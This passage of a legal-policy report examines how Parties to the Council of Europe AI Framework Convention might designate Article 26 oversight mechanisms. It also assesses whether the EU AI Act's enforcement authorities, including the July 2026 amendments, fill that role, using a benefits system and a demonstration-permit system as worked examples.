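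According to the same article, the government's general approach is to limit cross-sector rules to areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination, and to make other changes sector by sector where possible. This approach seems to favour several existing authorities over a new one, but a single body could still oversee the sectoral laws.

The other signatories would start from quite different institutions:

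- **Norway** applies EU data protection law through the European Economic Area, so its data protection authority can issue orders and fines. Its national human rights institution advises and does not handle individual complaints. In 2025 the government proposed its communications regulator, Nkom, as the co-ordinating supervisor for a Norwegian version of the EU AI Act. That proposal did not make Nkom an Article 26 mechanism, but Nkom would be a natural candidate for the role, alongside the human rights bodies.
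- **The United Kingdom** set out its approach in a 2023 white paper, which asked existing regulators to apply common AI principles within their own remits and did not propose a new AI regulator. Designating several regulators would fit that approach. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which is both an equality body and a national human rights institution, could cover a good deal of the Convention in Great Britain. The white paper predates the Convention, however, so it could not designate anyone under Article 26.
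- **Ukraine** gave its parliamentary human rights commissioner responsibility for data protection in 2014. One office has therefore combined a broad human rights mandate with specialist supervision, which makes this model worth considering for Article 26.
- **Japan** passed an AI law in 2025 that created a strategic headquarters under the prime minister to promote AI. A body with that leadership and purpose could hardly claim enough distance from the executive. The Personal Information Protection Commission is more independent, but its remit is personal data.

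Neither Norway's nor Ukraine's declaration in the register entry for the Council of Europe treaty names an oversight mechanism.

### The case for existing bodies, and the objections

The main argument for existing bodies is that they already have legal protection, experienced lawyers and contact with the people AI systems affect. Someone who loses welfare payments may not know that an algorithm was involved, but they may still complain to an equality body about discrimination or to a data protection authority about secrecy, and the body can discover the AI system while investigating. A new AI authority would have to build that flow of complaints from nothing.

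The risk of overloading existing bodies is a serious objection to using them, especially if a government adds the task without adding money. Article 26 partly addresses this, because paragraph 2 requires the mechanism to have the necessary resources, and designating a body without providing them would breach the treaty. A finance ministry may well ignore this requirement, since the Conference of the Parties can only make recommendations. But a new authority would need money too, probably more at first, and would compete for the same engineers, so the risk of overload is a good reason to fund existing bodies properly but only a weak reason to prefer a new one.

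Fragmentation is a stronger objection, because several authorities may each assume that another is dealing with a system, or they may give contradictory instructions. For example, an equality body might want an employer to record applicants' ethnicity to test a recruitment system for bias, while the data protection authority objects to collecting such sensitive data. Both would have a reasonable legal argument, but the employer could not satisfy both.

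The Weizenbaum-Institut reported that the German government's other reason for passing over the data protection commissioner was to avoid splitting responsibilities. Responsibilities would still be split under a single AI authority, because data protection and equality laws would still apply to AI and the bodies that enforce them would keep their jurisdiction. Those bodies would also have another authority to consult.

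Another objection is that equality bodies often support victims in court, while Article 26 requires impartiality. A company might reasonably object if the same officials helped a complainant and then decided the case. Norway separates the two functions, with an ombud that gives guidance and a tribunal that decides complaints. A human rights institution that had to approve government AI systems might become reluctant to criticise those systems later. It would be safer to let it investigate and advise, and to leave approvals and fines to regulators.

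Much therefore depends on how well the bodies co-operate. ENNHRI and Equinet recommended aligning the new overseers' roles and powers with those of existing human rights bodies, to avoid duplication and inconsistency and make use of their complementary powers. They also wanted governments to consult a wide range of interested groups before designating any overseer. Switzerland's Bundesamt für Justiz concluded that legislation should regulate co-ordination if several authorities shared the task.

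The bodies would need legal rules for working together, because informal meetings would not be enough. The law would have to let them exchange confidential files, which secrecy rules may otherwise prevent, and require them to forward complaints that belong elsewhere. It would also have to name a lead authority for systems that fall under several mandates or none. A shared team of engineers could serve all the bodies, so that a small equality body would not have to hire its own. With such rules, a country could keep its specialised bodies and make one of them responsible for the parts of the Convention outside the others' mandates.

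## Do the EU AI Act's authorities satisfy Article 26?

The AI Act's authorities come close to meeting Article 26's requirements for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the Act's rules on powers and expertise are more demanding than the Convention's. For other public-sector systems, the authorities have much less to enforce. The EU has ratified the Convention but has not named its oversight mechanism.

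### The EU's plan

In April 2026, EU governments decided to implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Council of the European Union gave examples of that other law, including the rules on data protection, discrimination, online platforms, political advertising and product safety.

In its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes the Convention's oversight system as "fully consistent" with enforcement under the AI Act. The Commission accepts that each Party must designate a domestic mechanism, and adds that at EU level it "will ensure monitoring and implementation" in accordance with the EU treaties.

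That phrase probably describes the Commission's ordinary job of making sure EU law is applied, though it could mean that the Commission is the Article 26 mechanism. The Commission would be an odd choice to check whether the EU is complying, because it will represent the EU in the Conference of the Parties.

Later documents do not settle this question. The European Parliament consented to ratification on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, in a short resolution that names no oversight body. The EU's two declarations under the Convention cover private companies and territory. When lawmakers amended the AI Act in July 2026, they gave the Commission new enforcement powers but did not link those powers to the Convention.

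The EU is a Party but its member states are not, so the EU owes the duty under Article 26 even though most of the authorities that would carry it out belong to the member states. This can work legally because agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states. In practice, however, the EU would have to answer to the other Parties for these authorities, even though 27 national governments largely control their leaders and budgets.

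### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on systems such as chatbots, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and policing. Most duties fall on providers, which develop the systems, and some on deployers, which use them.

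Market surveillance authorities are the main national enforcers. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can obtain documentation, datasets and source code, demand corrective measures and impose penalties. The text of the law, in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*, allows access to source code only when the authority needs it to assess whether a high-risk system meets the requirements and has already exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

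Article 70 of the Act requires these authorities to work independently, impartially and without bias. Member states must give them adequate money and equipment, and permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

A stricter rule applies to high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and democratic processes. For these systems, a member state must choose either a data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions of the EU's data protection directive for police, which include complete independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also supervises their AI systems and can fine the institutions. The only exception is the EU's Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

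The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and some systems that use them. It is part of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission.

Finally, each member state lists its fundamental rights authorities under Article 77. These are existing bodies, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, that can obtain information held under the Act when they need it for their own work.

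Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not guarantee the complainant a decision. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. Each member state decides how far authorities may fine its public bodies, so a ministry could be exempt from a fine that a company would have to pay.

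### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made three changes that matter for Article 26.

It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. For most systems, they had been due to start in August 2026. One official reason for the delay was that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

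The amendment also expanded the AI Office's role under Article 75. The Office alone now supervises the provider when the same company or corporate group develops both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it. It is also responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems, make their commitments binding and impose fines. National authorities still supervise some systems built on general-purpose models, including systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

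The amendment's third change was to how fundamental rights authorities obtain information under Article 77. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which has to get the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. The new text covers a wider range of information than the old one, which was limited to the high-risk uses in Annex III, and it requires the rights authorities and market surveillance authorities to assist each other. However, an equality body investigating a government system may now have to go through an authority of the same government. The amendment reduces this problem by preserving any power a rights body has under other laws to question a company or public agency directly.

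The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on the proposed amendment on 20 January 2026. The final Article 77 expressly preserves the rights bodies' independence and existing powers.

### The choices of national governments

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities and their notifying authorities, which approve the organisations that certify AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had designated both by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had taken some steps, and six had designated neither. All 27 had listed their fundamental rights authorities.

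Other counts are lower because they measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight states on the Commission's list of single points of contact in March, three of which the Commission marked as awaiting final national adoption.

Even the count of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark, which passed a law in 2025 designating its Agency for Digital Government, its data protection authority and its court administration. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that Denmark still lacked a national supervisor and a complaints route as new AI rules took effect. A formal designation may therefore cover only part of the Act.

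Governments have made very different choices:

| Member state | Designated or proposed market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Cyprus | The Commissioner of Communications |
| Finland | Several existing regulators, including those for energy and medicines |
| Hungary | The Minister for Enterprise Development |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency |
| Luxembourg (draft law) | Mainly the data protection authority |
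| Poland (draft law) | A new commission on AI |

Hungary's choice is the hardest to reconcile with Article 26. A minister who checks another ministry's AI system belongs to the same government, and is hardly distant enough from the executive. The Act also requires independence, so Hungary's choice may breach EU law as well as being a problem under the Convention. Luxembourg's proposal is much more likely to comply, because data protection authorities must already be completely independent.

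The lists of fundamental rights authorities also vary. Germany and Spain each list 20, while Hungary lists only its data protection authority and Latvia only its ombudsman. An equality body left off its government's list may have trouble using Article 77.

### How the Act compares with the Convention

| | The Convention | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights |
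| Systems covered | Public-sector systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, plus risks from private actors | Detailed duties for high-risk systems; bans and transparency duties for some others |
| Independence | Functional independence | Independence and impartiality; complete independence in policing, migration and justice |
| Powers | "Necessary powers", with no list | Access to documents, data and source code; inspections, corrective orders and fines |
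| Expertise | "Necessary" expertise and resources | Adequate resources and permanent staff with listed kinds of expertise |
| Complaints | An effective possibility of complaining to competent authorities | Anyone may complain, but with no guaranteed decision |
| Co-operation with rights bodies | Where practicable | A duty to co-operate closely and assist each other |

The Act's text matches or exceeds Article 26 on independence, powers, expertise and co-operation, but its authorities may not have enough resources. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's AI evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. That seems few for examining the most advanced AI models, although the figure excludes the rest of the AI Office and all national authorities.

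The AI Office's independence is also debatable. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, but nothing separates the Office from the commissioners, who want European companies to adopt more AI. The Office would probably still meet the standard of functional independence, because it mainly supervises companies, while the European Data Protection Supervisor checks the Commission's own systems. Its impartiality is more open to challenge, since the Commission both promotes and polices the industry.

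The larger differences concern purpose and coverage. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the internal market still comes first in the statement of purpose. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) argue in *Regulating AI from Europe* that the Convention mostly sets obligations of result, while the Act also sets obligations of means. For example, a provider might carry out every required risk assessment and still sell a system that leads to unfair decisions.

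The Act partly addresses this problem. If a high-risk system meets all the requirements but still endangers fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must consult the relevant rights body and require the provider or deployer to deal with the risk. The Act provides no equivalent power for systems that are not high-risk.

### A benefits system

If a national welfare agency uses an AI system to decide who qualifies for housing benefit, the system is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits. A provider can sometimes avoid that classification by showing that its system performs only a narrow task, but not if the system profiles people.

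Once the high-risk duties apply, several bodies could act:

- The market surveillance authority could examine the system's documentation and data, and order the provider or the agency to correct it or stop using it.
- The data protection authority could investigate the use of claimants' personal data and order the agency to stop processing it.
- The equality body could take up a case of discrimination, and use Article 77 to obtain the system's documentation if its government had listed it. If the documents were insufficient, it could ask the market surveillance authority to arrange technical tests.

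A claimant could complain to any of these bodies. Parona (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation from the deployer. But the market surveillance authority could not restore a lost benefit, so the claimant would still have to file an administrative appeal or go to court.

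This oversight is fairly strong but has two weaknesses. The Act does not require complete independence for supervisors in the field of welfare, so in Hungary the supervisor could be a minister. The timetable is also slow. If the agency starts using the system before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the system's design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. Until then, the data protection authority and the equality body would do most of the oversight.

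Supervision may also be split. If the provider built the system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the provider while the national authority supervised the welfare agency. The national authority could ask the Office to investigate the provider, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would investigate. In August 2026 the Commission also opened a tool for public complaints about matters under the Office's exclusive supervision, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

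### A permit system outside the high-risk list

A city could use AI to predict disorder at planned demonstrations and decide which ones to restrict. The system would score each application by its route, expected turnout and political cause. The applicants would be associations, so the system would use almost no personal data.

The system could seriously interfere with freedom of assembly, and a public authority runs it, so the Convention clearly applies. But Annex III does not list permits for demonstrations. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus cites scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of systems outside the high-risk category whose biases can restrict people's rights.

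The market surveillance authority could check whether the city was using a banned practice. It could also evaluate the system if it suspected a danger to fundamental rights, but only against the Act's own requirements, very few of which would apply. The organisers could complain to the authority, but it would probably have no legal basis for ordering a change.

As with the police patrol system, the data protection authority would have little jurisdiction, and a national human rights institution could usually only make recommendations. The equality body would also have difficulty acting, because EU discrimination law does not protect political opinion as such. The organisers could ask a court to overturn a refusal, but Article 26 is meant to ensure that the city's system is monitored, which a court does not do.

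The result would be different if the city scored individual applicants for taxi licences. The data protection authority could then investigate and issue orders, and the equality body could act against ethnic discrimination in access to self-employment. The remaining gap is therefore mainly in public-sector systems that use little personal data and do not discriminate on a protected ground. Such systems are probably few, but some could affect democratic rights central to the Convention.

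### Does other EU law fill the gap?

The Commission's best legal argument comes from Article 26(2), under which mechanisms oversee the Convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". The EU has given effect to the Convention through the AI Act and related laws. On this argument, authorities that enforce those laws are overseeing everything Article 26 requires.

Relying on the AI Act's authorities works well where EU law covers the system in question, but it cannot justify leaving public-sector systems that fall under the Convention without oversight. Otherwise, a Party could avoid oversight by not legislating, and the Parties that did the least to implement the Convention would need the least oversight. The Commission is right that the two oversight systems are consistent, but they can be consistent even if one covers less than the other.

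In *Retroactive Implementation*, De Conca argues more broadly that the AI Act is the wrong instrument for the Convention, because product-safety law should deal with hazards that technical and procedural measures can control. She also criticises the Act's lack of individual rights and its limited remedies, though the criticism of remedies is more relevant to Article 14 than to Article 26. Her point about product safety is directly relevant to oversight, because an authority trained to check technical files may miss harms that the files do not describe.

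Parona is more optimistic and sees the two instruments as complementary, especially when national authorities enforce them. But he notes that the Act relies heavily on private standards bodies and providers' self-assessments, an approach he considers alien to the Convention. National authorities could correct for this by working closely with rights bodies, as Article 77 now requires.

Other EU laws help in particular sectors. Verfassungsblog (2024), a legal blog, cites the Digital Services Act for social media, the Media Freedom Act for news, and the Platform Workers Directive for companies that manage workers by algorithm. None of these would help the organisers of the demonstration. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only if they fall within the areas already listed there and are as risky as the existing uses.

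National law could provide the missing oversight, for instance by giving a member state's ombudsman binding powers over every public-sector AI system. But the Council's decision allows implementation "exclusively" through EU law, so it is unclear whether the EU could count a purely national mandate towards its own duty under Article 26. An EU law requiring each member state to make one body responsible for the remaining public-sector systems would avoid this difficulty.
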